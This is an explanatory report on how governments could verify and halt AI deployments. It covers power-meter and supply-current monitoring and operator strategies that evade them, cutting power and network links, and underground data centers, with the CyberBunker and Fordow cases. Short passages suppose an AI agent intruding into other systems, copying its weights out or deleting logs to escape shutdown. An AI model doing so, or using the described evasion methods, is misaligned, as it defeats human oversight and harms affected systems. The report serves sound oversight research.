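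Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter for a whole building. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, but in simulations their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best evasion strategy disguised the rhythm in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 percent of the runs.

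These methods would help to enforce a ban on training. But a halt usually concerns inference, which lacks the rhythm of training, and officials need to distinguish one model's inference from another's. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an approach that seems closer to what they need. A verifier records a chip's supply current while it does permitted work, then raises an alarm whenever later readings look different. On one chip running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But an operator who secretly ran training during the reference recording could blind the monitor without causing any alarms.

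Even a perfected version of this method might not identify a forbidden model. If someone removes a model's safeguards by adjusting its weights, the altered model performs nearly the same arithmetic as the original and would probably draw nearly the same current. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, would be very hard to distinguish by the current they draw.

Power readings also set only a loose limit on hidden work. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for other work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this effect on Nvidia A100 chips and found a schedule that hid extra work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity. Under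 the strictest conditions they considered, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. If officials ordered an operator to stop one model but keep serving others, a power meter alone could miss substantial continued use of the prohibited model.

A more direct approach is to check the computation itself. The operator would declare which model it ran and what the inputs and outputs were, and a verifier would rerun a sample on trusted machines to see whether the results matched. This requires a trustworthy record of what the cluster did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making this record at the connection through which all requests enter and all answers leave the data center. The method would reveal little about a model working entirely inside the building.

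For a public product, officials can also send the model requests, as Willison did in June 2026, though this tests only customers' access.

### Methods that officials could use now

Wasil and colleagues divided ten verification methods into three groups. A government can use five of them without the other country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require the other country to admit inspectors to data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reports of unauthorized use, depend on features in the chips. Wasil and colleagues also described a way to evade each of the five unilateral methods. For example, an operator could place a data center inside a power plant or buy chips through shell companies.

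Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification for use against a state determined to cheat: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judged that a state could probably circumvent the first three until researchers made substantial progress. The last three, which rely mainly on people, could begin much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Baker and colleagues treated satellite images as a supplement because an operator can hide from them.

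The methods based on people depend on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini contain 287, 529 and 1,254 names. However, those people developed the models, and running a copied model could take far fewer. Baker and colleagues also studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions do not extend to a small deployment.

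*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as deployable now but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which involve short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, are not yet feasible. If inspectors cannot travel, they can use live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these tours as relatively established. A tour can confirm that chips are where the owner claims, but it cannot show which model they are running.

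### How investigators found Natanz and Fordow

These kinds of evidence helped expose Iran's two main uranium enrichment plants, which the government had kept secret. Iran began building the plant at Natanz in about 2001. An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly revealed it in August 2002. Once analysts knew where to look, commercial satellite photographs confirmed the site that December, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones*.

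Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, stayed secret for longer. Satellite images show construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors. Iran claimed work on the enrichment plant itself began in the second half of 2007. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* put the start between January 2006 and June 2007.

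Iran disclosed the plant to the inspectors in a letter dated September 21, 2009, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly four days later. By then the plant had been under construction for at least two years and perhaps nearly four. Several governments had given the inspectors detailed design information, which matched what the inspectors found when they visited in October. The plant had space for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but Iran had not yet installed any.

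The early images had been available for years but did not show what the tunnels were for. In *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), Brannan told IPS that the site had looked like many other mountain tunnels and that the Iranian military had hundreds of them. Much later, documents from an Iranian archive linked the site to a military enrichment project meant to produce material for one or two nuclear weapons a year, according to *The Fordow Enrichment Plant* by the Institute for Science and International Security. Since the June 2025 strikes on Fordow and other sites, the institute has been following new construction at a mountain near Natanz, according to its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

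At both plants, people or intelligence agencies supplied information that the images could not. But both plants were found, and the record cannot include secret sites that nobody has found.

### How far the comparison holds

A large AI data center should be much easier to find than an enrichment plant. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) calculates that 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design would use about 200 kilowatts and occupy 500 square meters, which makes such a plant very hard to detect in satellite images. At the same power per machine, the 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow would have drawn about 0.6 megawatts. One building at Abilene draws about 147 megawatts, roughly 250 times as much.

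The advantage disappears for a small deployment. Habib's 200 kilowatts would power perhaps 150 to 200 H100s, enough to run many copies of most models. Such a cluster would be about as hard to find as a small enrichment plant, and it would not need uranium or specialized centrifuge parts, whose movements can reveal a nuclear program.

Inspectors inside an enrichment plant can also sample the tiny particles of uranium that enrichment leaves on surfaces. In 2009 the IAEA used such samples from Natanz to check that Iran had not exceeded its declared level of enrichment. AI inspectors lack this advantage because a chip leaves no physical residue that identifies the model it ran last month. The nearest equivalent is a log file, which the operator can alter or delete.

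### Finding satellites and identifying their work

The location of an orbital data center is usually public. The US Space Force publishes the orbits of most satellites, and amateur astronomers track many of the military ones it leaves out.

A satellite's size limits the number of chips it can hold. A solar-powered satellite needs large panels, and outsiders can find their area in company filings or measure it in photographs taken by telescopes and other satellites. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter. If the panels convert a quarter of it into electricity, 300 square meters provide about 100 kilowatts, enough for roughly 80 H100s. Outsiders could therefore estimate a constellation's maximum computing capacity, perhaps more accurately than that of a data center with no visible cooling.

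Identifying which model a satellite is running is harder than identifying one in a data center on the ground. An operator can send the same weights to thousands of identical satellites and move work among them without changing anything visible from Earth. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, and narrow laser beams between satellites are difficult to intercept. An infrared telescope might distinguish a busy satellite from an idle one by the heat of its radiators, but satellites running different models would look alike if they used the same amount of power.

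Inspectors cannot attach a current probe or network recorder to a satellite after launch, so a government that wants either one must require that it be installed beforehand. Without such equipment, officials who did not trust the operator's records would have to treat every satellite in the constellation as a possible host of the model.

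## Cutting power and network connections at a data center

Once officials know which building holds the chips, they can try to stop the chips from outside by having the utility cut the electricity or the telecom companies cut the data lines. A large data center may keep running for a day or more after losing grid power because it has its own generators. Cutting the data lines disconnects the site immediately, but the chips keep computing.

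### Batteries, generators and fuel

Engineers design data centers to survive power cuts. When the grid voltage drops, batteries take over almost instantly. Some sites use large battery units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, and others put a small unit in every rack of servers. The batteries last only minutes, but that is long enough for diesel generators to start. Other sites use a spinning flywheel to supply power for the few seconds before the diesel engine takes over. The generators also have to run the cooling equipment, because chips soon overheat and shut down without it. Overheating is a greater constraint underground.

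After that, the site depends on fuel. At 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a building that draws 100 megawatts burns 27,000 liters an hour, or about 1.3 million liters in 48 hours. Operators commonly store enough for a day or two and arrange deliveries for longer outages. A large road tanker carries about 34,000 liters, so once the tanks were empty, the building would need a new tanker every 75 minutes. Police could easily stop that many trucks, so cutting the grid connection and banning deliveries would probably stop a fully loaded building within a couple of days.

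An operator who wanted to keep one model running could make the fuel last much longer by switching off other equipment. At a load of 5 megawatts, 1.3 million liters would last about 40 days. At one to two kilowatts per chip, 5 megawatts supports 2,500 to 5,000 chips, enough to run many copies of a model. Other customers in the building would lose service first, while the model that officials wanted to stop might keep running.

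### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

Faults on a power line in Virginia tested these backup systems on a large scale on July 10, 2024. At about 7 p.m., a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to switch the line back on, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centers, according to *Incident Review*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

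The data centers' own controls, not the utility, had switched them to backup power. Some of these controls count voltage disturbances, and if they detect three within about a minute, they take the site off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC attributed most of the loss to this feature. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours.

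A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure took another line out of service, and 2,970 megawatts of data centers switched to backup power. With less demand on the system, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand across grid operator PJM's region fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 percent. PJM brought supply and demand back within their normal limits in nine minutes.

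If the utility had deliberately cut off the same data centers, they would at first have responded in much the same way, by switching to backup power and keeping their computers running. The 2026 event also points to a risk for other electricity users, because suddenly disconnecting several gigawatts of data centers can disturb a whole region's supply. A government that wanted to cut off many sites would therefore need to do it in stages while power plants reduced their output.

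### The Texas power to disconnect

Texas has a law that lets officials take data centers off the grid, although legislators wrote it to prevent blackouts. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, sets rules for new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. It works mainly through the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the company that operates most of the Texas grid. The law provides for disconnection in three situations:

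- If a site has generators that can supply at least half its demand, ERCOT can have the utility require it to start them or reduce its consumption. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves available on the market.
- If ERCOT has to order blackouts, utilities must be able to cut off large customers that joined the high-voltage network after 2025. Critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt.
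- If a data center shares a grid connection with an existing power plant, the commission can require it to reduce its load during certain events.

In the first situation, the operator can choose to start its generators and keep every chip running. The law protects the grid equally well whether or not it does, because the law is about how much electricity a site takes from other customers.

The commission has already applied the rules for shared connections. In April and May 2026 it approved a 265-megawatt data center beside a wind farm and a 760-megawatt one beside a gas plant. Both must reduce their consumption or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of being told to, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). In July the commission set the same deadline for a second data center at the wind farm, a 260-megawatt AI site that the developer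 Crusoe had planned with Google. Crusoe objected that shutting down within 30 minutes would damage servers and could lose data. The commission replied that companies accept such risks in return for a faster connection, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). If necessary, the site can be physically disconnected at its circuit breakers, Construction Dive reported.

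ERCOT has rules and software for carrying out such orders. ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2025) requires large sites to have breakers that the transmission operator can open remotely. At sites that share a connection with a power plant, the company that represents the site in the electricity market directs the breakers instead. The rules also require new connections to be designed so that losing a single line cannot remove more than 1,000 megawatts of demand.

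*New Market Facing Functionalities* (Hartmann and Badri, 2026) describes the control-room software. An ERCOT employee enters the number of megawatts to cut, the notice period and the end time. The software can then choose sites at random from a group, send them instructions and display how much each one has reduced its consumption. A system for halting AI could use most of the same parts, including a register of sites, a deadline and a way to check compliance. But it would have to select sites by what they were running, which electricity meters don't measure.

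Much of the Texas system is still unfinished. In August 2026, ERCOT's *89th Legislative Session* (2026) listed the requirement that utilities be able to cut off large customers during blackouts as "not started", because ERCOT was waiting for direction from the commission. The commission adopted new connection standards in September, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). ERCOT had already scheduled a workshop for October 6 to present draft rules for the other disconnections. Data center companies have also argued that ERCOT cannot regulate retail electricity customers at all, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. They made that argument in a dispute over separate rules that require them to stay connected through brief disturbances.

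Even a finished system would not give officials legal authority to stop an AI model. Senate Bill 6 applies when electricity is short or the grid is at risk, and a dangerous model running on a healthy grid meets neither condition. Legislators could put the same deadlines and remote breaker requirements in an AI law, but that law would also have to cover the generators.

During a winter storm in January 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy used its emergency authority to let ERCOT order data centers to run on their backup generators as a last resort (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, Department of Energy, 2026). The department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation was available nationwide (*US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources*, Click2Houston, 2026). Days later it issued similar orders for other grids. In *Wright uses deep freeze to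 unleash data center generators*, Wittenberg (2026) warned that the orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions. Cutting grid power to halt an AI system could also expose them to these emissions if the operator ran its diesel generators for days.

### Data centers with their own power plants

Cutting the grid supply has no effect on a data center that never uses it. White & Case reports that a developer at the Texas wind farm site is building 933 megawatts of gas turbines with no connection to the grid. The site's two grid-connected data centers would together draw only 525 megawatts. ERCOT could order those two off the grid, but it could not cut power to a data center that ran only on the turbines.

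Gas turbines still need fuel, which usually arrives by pipeline. Officials could order the pipeline company to stop deliveries, but they would need legal authority over that company. The same pipeline might also supply homes or a public power station. An operator with a second fuel in storage could keep the turbines running for some time.

Solar power has no fuel supplier to cut off. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output, a 100-megawatt data center needs about 400 megawatts of panels, plus batteries for nights and cloudy days. The panels would be easy to see, but officials would have to disconnect them at the site. A smaller array could still power a few racks of chips indefinitely. In orbit, every satellite has its own solar panels, so there is no outside supply to cut.

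Senate Bill 6 may encourage data centers to rely less on the grid. After the July decision, GridTracker co-founder Chris Talley said that data centers sharing a connection with a power plant would essentially need full backup capacity for a meaningful period, Construction Dive reported, though he called this an untested assumption. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could also encourage long-duration storage and data centers that operate entirely off the grid. If they are right, a law that makes data centers easier to disconnect could also lead operators to build ones that keep running after being disconnected.

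### Cutting the network

An operator can isolate a data center by shutting down the routers that connect it to the outside world. If the operator refuses, officials have to get the telecom companies to disconnect the site. Large sites usually have lines from several companies, which enter the building at different points so that one damaged cable does not take everything offline. Officials would also have to find any private lines to the operator's other data centers and any emergency satellite or mobile connection. If they missed one, the model might still be able to send and receive data.

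When the last network connection closes, users lose the service and the model can no longer act on outside systems, but the chips still have power. A chatbot soon goes idle without incoming requests, while a training run or an agent working on files stored at the site could continue for days.

Isolation is most useful early, against a system that is already acting without permission. Suppose a model starts breaking into another company's computers, as an agent did in the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. If the model still runs only in its developer's data center, cutting the network stops it from directing the intrusion and from sending its weights elsewhere. Officials might have very little time, because a one-terabyte file can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 80 seconds. If they suspect that a model is trying to copy itself, they should cut the network before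 the power, because the generators could keep the network equipment running too. Leaving the power on also lets investigators examine the machines' working memory, which a complete loss of power would erase.

Isolation achieves much less if the system has already placed copies of itself or other programs on outside machines. Those keep running, and an operator that controlled them through the isolated site may no longer be able to stop them. An agent whose program runs on someone else's server might switch to another company's model. Inside the isolated building, a system that has gained control of other machines could still delete logs or interfere with the cooling, so staff would need to go in and switch the machines off.

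Cutting a data center's network connections can also prevent its own staff from reaching its systems remotely. On October 4, 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. Engineers could not repair the fault remotely because their tools relied on the same network. They had to go to the data centers, where security measures slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours. Operators that plan to stop a model by remote command should therefore send the command before isolating the site, or keep a separate, secure connection for their staff.

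### Harm to other users of the building

A fire in South Korea shows what can happen when a whole data center goes down. On the evening of September 26, 2025, a backup battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon while workers were preparing to move it. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put the fire out. The government initially counted 647 systems offline and later raised the total to 709. People lost access to mobile identity cards, postal banking and the main website for official documents. Civil servants lost 858 terabytes of files from a storage service that had no backup outside the building.

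The fire directly damaged only 96 of the systems in the first count. Staff shut down the others to protect them from overheating. After two weeks, about 30 percent of all the systems were working again, so most of the undamaged ones were still off. Many of these relied on equipment in the damaged part of the building. Some systems were still down after a month.

A planned power cut should do much less damage, because it doesn't burn equipment and the batteries allow a few minutes for an orderly shutdown. But restoring power would not immediately restore every service. A hospital that keeps a working copy of its software in another city might lose access for minutes, while one that depends entirely on the affected building could lose it for days. Officials can reduce this harm by finding out in advance who shares the building and which of them have working backups elsewhere.

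## Underground data centers

Engineers call a site hardened if it can keep working under attack or without outside services. The term means little unless the threat is specified. The threat could be thieves, bombs, the loss of power and water, or the government of the country where the site stands, and protection against one may be useless against another. For example, a steel door that keeps out burglars doesn't exempt the operator from a court order, and a bunker that could survive a nuclear explosion still depends on diesel delivered by road.

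### Bunkers built for nuclear war

Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, is the best documented of the American Cold War bunkers. The US military began excavating it in 1961 for a command center that would keep tracking Soviet bombers and missiles during a nuclear attack. Its 15 buildings stand on more than 1,300 springs under about 600 meters of granite, and steel doors weighing 25 tons can seal the entrance in 40 seconds, according to Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors*. The complex covers about two hectares and cost $142.4 million, according to *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013), by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command. NORAD moved its main command center to a nearby base in 2008 and keeps the mountain as a backup.

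The complex normally takes electricity from the city utility. It also has six diesel generators. *Airmen operate America's fortress* (Chavana) puts each at more than 1,700 kilowatts, or about 10 megawatts in total. The fan-edited Military Wiki lists 1.9 million liters of stored diesel. If that is right, the generators could run at full power for about four weeks. Springs in the rock supply more water than the complex needs.

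Raven Rock, in Pennsylvania, is the Pentagon's wartime backup. The Army started digging in 1951 and by 1953 had finished three buildings about 200 meters below the summit. By 1963 engineers had strengthened the bunker to withstand a blast of roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. It contains emergency operations centers for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and Vice President Dick Cheney took refuge there after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Little about its doors and supplies is public, and the Defense Department forbids visitors to photograph, sketch or map the site without permission.

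Both bunkers can withstand bombs and the loss of utilities, but they offer no such protection against the US government, which owns the land, employs the guards and buys the diesel. If the president wanted to stop an AI system running inside Cheyenne Mountain, the order would go down the chain of command and the granite would make no difference. The stored supplies would matter only if the people inside refused. Officials could then cut the power and data lines and wait for the supplies to run out, which might take a month or more.

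A foreign government has none of these options. It can only ask for a shutdown, threaten or attack, and the builders designed the data center inside the mountain with an attack in mind.

### Data centers in mines and old bunkers

Companies have turned many smaller bunkers and mines into data centers. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* lists a British nuclear bunker that Cyberfort operates, Pionen in Stockholm, Mount10's "Swiss Fort Knox" and Iron Mountain's underground sites in the United States. These companies sell protection against burglars, storms, fires and power cuts. They have registered offices and obey court orders, so an official who wanted to stop a model at one of these sites would proceed much as they would at a data center above ground.

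Most of these sites are small by the standards of AI. Pionen's two backup engines produce 1.5 megawatts. Iron Mountain's data center in a former limestone mine in western Pennsylvania has a capacity on the order of 10 megawatts. The Lefdal mine, beside a Norwegian fjord, is much larger. Its owners have advertised room for more than 200 megawatts, but Norway's national supercomputer, which went into the mine in 2025, has only 304 AI chips. Tencent has a data center in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou, in southwestern China, that can reportedly hold 300,000 servers. At 300 watts each, they would draw 90 megawatts. But Tencent planned the site for ordinary cloud servers, and it is unclear how many it has installed or how many of those are in the tunnels.

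Large AI campuses need hundreds of megawatts or even a gigawatt of power and cover hundreds or thousands of acres (Fortune, 2026). No publicly known underground site operated at that scale in 2025 or 2026. Lefdal might have space for a mid-sized AI data center, and Tencent's tunnels might draw more than half as much power as one building at OpenAI's Abilene site. Cheyenne Mountain's generators could support only 5,000 to 10,000 AI chips.

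Interest in underground data centers is growing. *Hardened compute* (Miller, 2026) describes governments and companies investing in fortified data centers because of geopolitical tension and the demands of AI. In October 2026, a firm called The Renaissance System presented a design for an underground site that would hold up to 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment on a 30-acre footprint, without using grid electricity or municipal water (Salivio, 2026, *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*). The site is only a design so far. The firm plans to license it to others and hopes to sign its first deals in Virginia in 2027.

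Since there is no giant underground campus, nobody is likely to be training the largest models inside a mountain, but inference needs far less power and could still be done there. Pionen's 1.5 megawatts would run 750 to 1,500 chips, enough for many copies of a model, and hundreds of disused bunkers and mines are at least as large as Pionen.

### Why heat ties a buried site to the surface

Burying a data center would hide its noise and unattractive buildings, but practical constraints make this difficult, as Fadilpasic (2026) points out in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*. One of the hardest constraints for a large AI site is heat, which water or air must carry away continuously.

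The amount required follows from one equation:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic meter × rise in temperature)

A cubic meter of water absorbs about 4.2 megajoules per degree Celsius of warming. To remove 100 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees, the operator has to pump 100 ÷ (4.2 × 10), or about 2.4 cubic meters a second. A cubic meter of air absorbs only about 1.2 kilojoules per degree, so removing the same heat with air that warms by 15 degrees takes about 5,500 cubic meters a second.

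That much air is impractical deep underground. Even at 10 meters a second, a strong wind, it would need a tunnel with a cross-section of 550 square meters, and the hot air would need a second tunnel to get out. The main chambers at Cheyenne Mountain are about 14 meters wide and 18 meters high, so the intake tunnel alone would need more than twice the cross-section of one. Water is much easier. At 2 meters a second, it would fit through a pipe about 1.2 meters across, and a second pipe would carry it back.

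But the warm water has to lose its heat before it returns, usually through cooling towers on the surface or to a river, lake or sea. Towers that removed 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would use about 3,500 cubic meters of fresh water a day. The Renaissance design would produce ten times as much heat. Without municipal water, it would need a private supply or a large field of air coolers, either of which would be hard to hide.

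An operator could store the heat underground for a while. Cheyenne Mountain uses a reservoir of about 17,000 cubic meters as a heat sink. If it absorbed 100 megawatts of heat, the reservoir would warm by 10 degrees in two hours. The rock is little help because granite conducts heat slowly. If the air in a tunnel is 20 degrees warmer than the rock, each square meter of wall absorbs roughly 100 watts after a day and less than 20 after a month. By then, absorbing 100 megawatts would take more than five square kilometers of wall.

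So a large underground site has pipes or shafts that lead to the surface. These help a government find the site, unless the operator can release the heat into deep water. They also give whoever controls the surface another way to stop the chips. Without cooling, the servers at a densely packed AI site usually shut down within minutes, even if the generators have weeks of fuel left. Officials might therefore halt the site faster by having the water company close a valve than by having the utility cut the power.

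The advantage is smaller for smaller deployments. A 1-megawatt cluster needs only 24 liters of water a second, and Cheyenne Mountain's reservoir could absorb its heat for about eight days. The cluster's outlet could look like the ventilation of a road tunnel or a working mine.

### How German police closed the CyberBunker

A Dutchman known as Xennt tried to build a data center that could resist the state. In about 2000 he opened a hosting business in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. Krebs on Security (2019) reports that firefighters investigating a fire there in 2002 found a drug laboratory among the servers. In June 2013 a foundation he chaired bought a second bunker from the German government. It was in Traben-Trarbach, a small town on the Moselle, and had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms on a fenced 13-hectare site.

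The government had advertised the bunker with its emergency generator, air conditioning and data cabling in place. Removing the equipment would have taken time and money, and bunkers are difficult to sell, as *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* (2019) explains. The buyers could therefore start with much of what they needed.

CyberBunker promised customers a "stay online policy, no matter what!" According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2023), its website advertised protection from earthquakes, plane crashes, atomic bombs, and authorities and governments that might want to take a server offline. Customers didn't have to give their names, and more than 90 percent of payments were in bitcoin. The group registered most of its internet addresses to a Dutch shell company, so that police inquiries led to the wrong firm. About 84 percent of customers used their servers for crime. One of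 these customers was Wall Street Market, once the world's second-largest online market for illegal drugs.

The concrete bunker depended on one company for its internet connection. The group left about 80 percent of abuse complaints unread and ignored most of the others. It switched servers off in only a few cases, and the BGH found that it did so because it feared its internet provider would otherwise block its addresses or disconnect the whole bunker.

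The police began investigating in 2014 after a tip from the area. They spent nearly five years analyzing data and then five months planning the raid. Much of that time probably went into gathering the proof that German law requires. DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019) explains that German hosting companies are not liable for their customers' crimes unless prosecutors can prove that the companies knew about the crimes and supported them. A law that allowed officials to order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system would not need to require such proof, so officials could act much sooner.

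The police got around the bunker's defenses largely by deceiving the people who ran it. They placed an undercover gardener and a cleaner on the site and lured the operators out before the raid, according to *a quick note on the so called cyberbunker*, a blog post by gavans about a 2023 documentary in which police described the operation. On the evening of September 26, 2019, more than 600 officers, including the federal police's elite unit, GSG 9, moved in but found none of the suspects inside. Other officers arrested seven people at a local restaurant and in a town near Frankfurt, DatacenterDynamics reported. The police seized about 200 servers.

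Johannes Kunz, the regional police chief, considered just getting into the complex a success because it was "still secured at the highest military level" (KSL, *Germany shuts down illegal data center in former NATO bunker*). The operators were at dinner, so presumably nobody was inside to lock the doors or erase the servers.

In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organization. The leader was sentenced to five years and nine months in prison, six others received prison terms ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth received a suspended sentence. Prosecutors had also charged the group with aiding about 249,000 illegal transactions, according to DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021), but the court acquitted the defendants of aiding their customers' crimes.

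The BGH upheld the convictions and the partial acquittals in September 2023. It held that a business designed from the start to shield crime from the state cannot use the legal protection that ordinary hosting companies have. It also ordered the Trier court to reconsider its refusal to confiscate the seized equipment, so who would keep the machines was still unsettled four years after the raid. A government that seizes AI chips could face a similar dispute.

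The raid shut down everything in the building but was less effective against the customers. Prosecutors opened 227 cases against them but had to drop most because they could not identify the customers, according to Dissent (2021), *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany*. One criminal forum that had rented space in the bunker changed hosting companies regularly, sometimes daily. Anyone with a spare copy of a model's weights could move in the same way, although finding thousands of AI chips at short notice is harder than renting an ordinary web server.

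Seizing the bunker's servers intact also gave police data that helped them read messages on Exclu, an encrypted messaging service. In February 2023, police in several countries arrested 48 people connected with the service.

### The bombing of Fordow

The United States could not send police to Fordow, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant that three Western governments exposed in 2009. Its halls lie an estimated 80 to 90 meters inside a mountain. Early on June 22, 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on Iran, 12 on Fordow and 2 on Natanz. The GBU-57 weighs about 13.6 metric tons. It is the heaviest non-nuclear bomb in the American arsenal and had never been used in combat before. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at a third site, near Isfahan.

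General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said that the bombs at Fordow had struck two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete shortly before the attack. The plant needed the shafts for air, and they were the weak points in the rock. Caine also said that specialists at a Pentagon agency had studied the site for more than 15 years.

Official estimates of the damage soon diverged:

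- President Trump said on the night of the attack that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites.
- A preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked on June 24, estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The agency had low confidence in this estimate.
- The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said a day later that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild.
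- The Pentagon said on July 2 that the program had lost one to two years.
- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working, but that Iran could have some machines enriching uranium again within months.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they do not all measure the same thing. Fordow could be unusable for years while the program recovered sooner with other centrifuges at another site. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, before the attack. This material could be moved, and an operator could move a model's weights in the same way.

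Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July 2025, and the agency's inspectors left the country. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but they had not returned to Fordow when the United States and Israel began a second bombing campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. At that point the IAEA could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. For at least eight months, outsiders judged the results of the first attack from satellite images, intelligence and calculations of what the bombs should have done.

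An underground data center might be harder to disable by bombing than an underground centrifuge plant. Grossi was confident about the centrifuges largely because they spin extremely fast and break when shaken. Chips have no moving parts, so a nearby explosion could cut their power and cooling and still leave many of them usable elsewhere, if someone could dig them out.

### What control of the territory changes

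Rock made little difference at the CyberBunker in Traben-Trarbach because Germany governed the land around it. German police could watch the roads, put their own people on the staff, arrest the operators in a restaurant, and take as long as they needed to get through the doors. Afterwards they could count the machines in the server rooms. Rock mattered much more at Fordow, in Iran, where the United States had to gather information and act from a distance and had no reliable way to check the result after its attack.

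A government with an underground data center on its territory should therefore mainly ask whether it has the legal power and the people to go in. A foreign government should ask whether the host government would cooperate. If a model were running in a Norwegian mine, American officials who wanted it stopped would do far better to call the Norwegian government than to attack the mine. If the host government owned the system or was protecting its operator, the data center's depth would matter again. Some governments might then try to deter the operator by threatening an attack.

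Some cases between these two are harder. A government may have legal authority over the territory but no control over the armed group that holds the site. An AI system might also run in one of the country's own military bunkers, and the officials with the legal power to stop it might not have clearance to enter.

Before CyberBunker opened, Germany could have removed the bunker's data cabling or sold the site on condition that inspectors could enter. A government that licenses an underground data center could require plans of every tunnel, pipe and cable, a cooling shutoff outside the doors, and access for inspectors at short notice. These conditions would be cheap to meet at the planning stage, but it might be impossible to impose them on a hostile operator later.

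### When strong security helps

Strong physical security can also make a halt more complete. If it has kept anyone from copying the model's weights, closing the site may stop the model everywhere.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes what such protection would require. It defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

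| Security level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including carrying out a storage drive, exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, and bribing or threatening employees. Building a data center inside a mountain protects against few of these. It helps most if the operator also limits the site's network connections and the number of people with access. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This would also give officials an inventory of the copies, which they usually lack.

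Developers could not reach level 5 in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues thought that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Commercial use is another obstacle, because a company with a popular product needs copies of its model in many data centers and cannot keep them all in one vault. The argument for strong security therefore applies best to models that are used internally or still in training.

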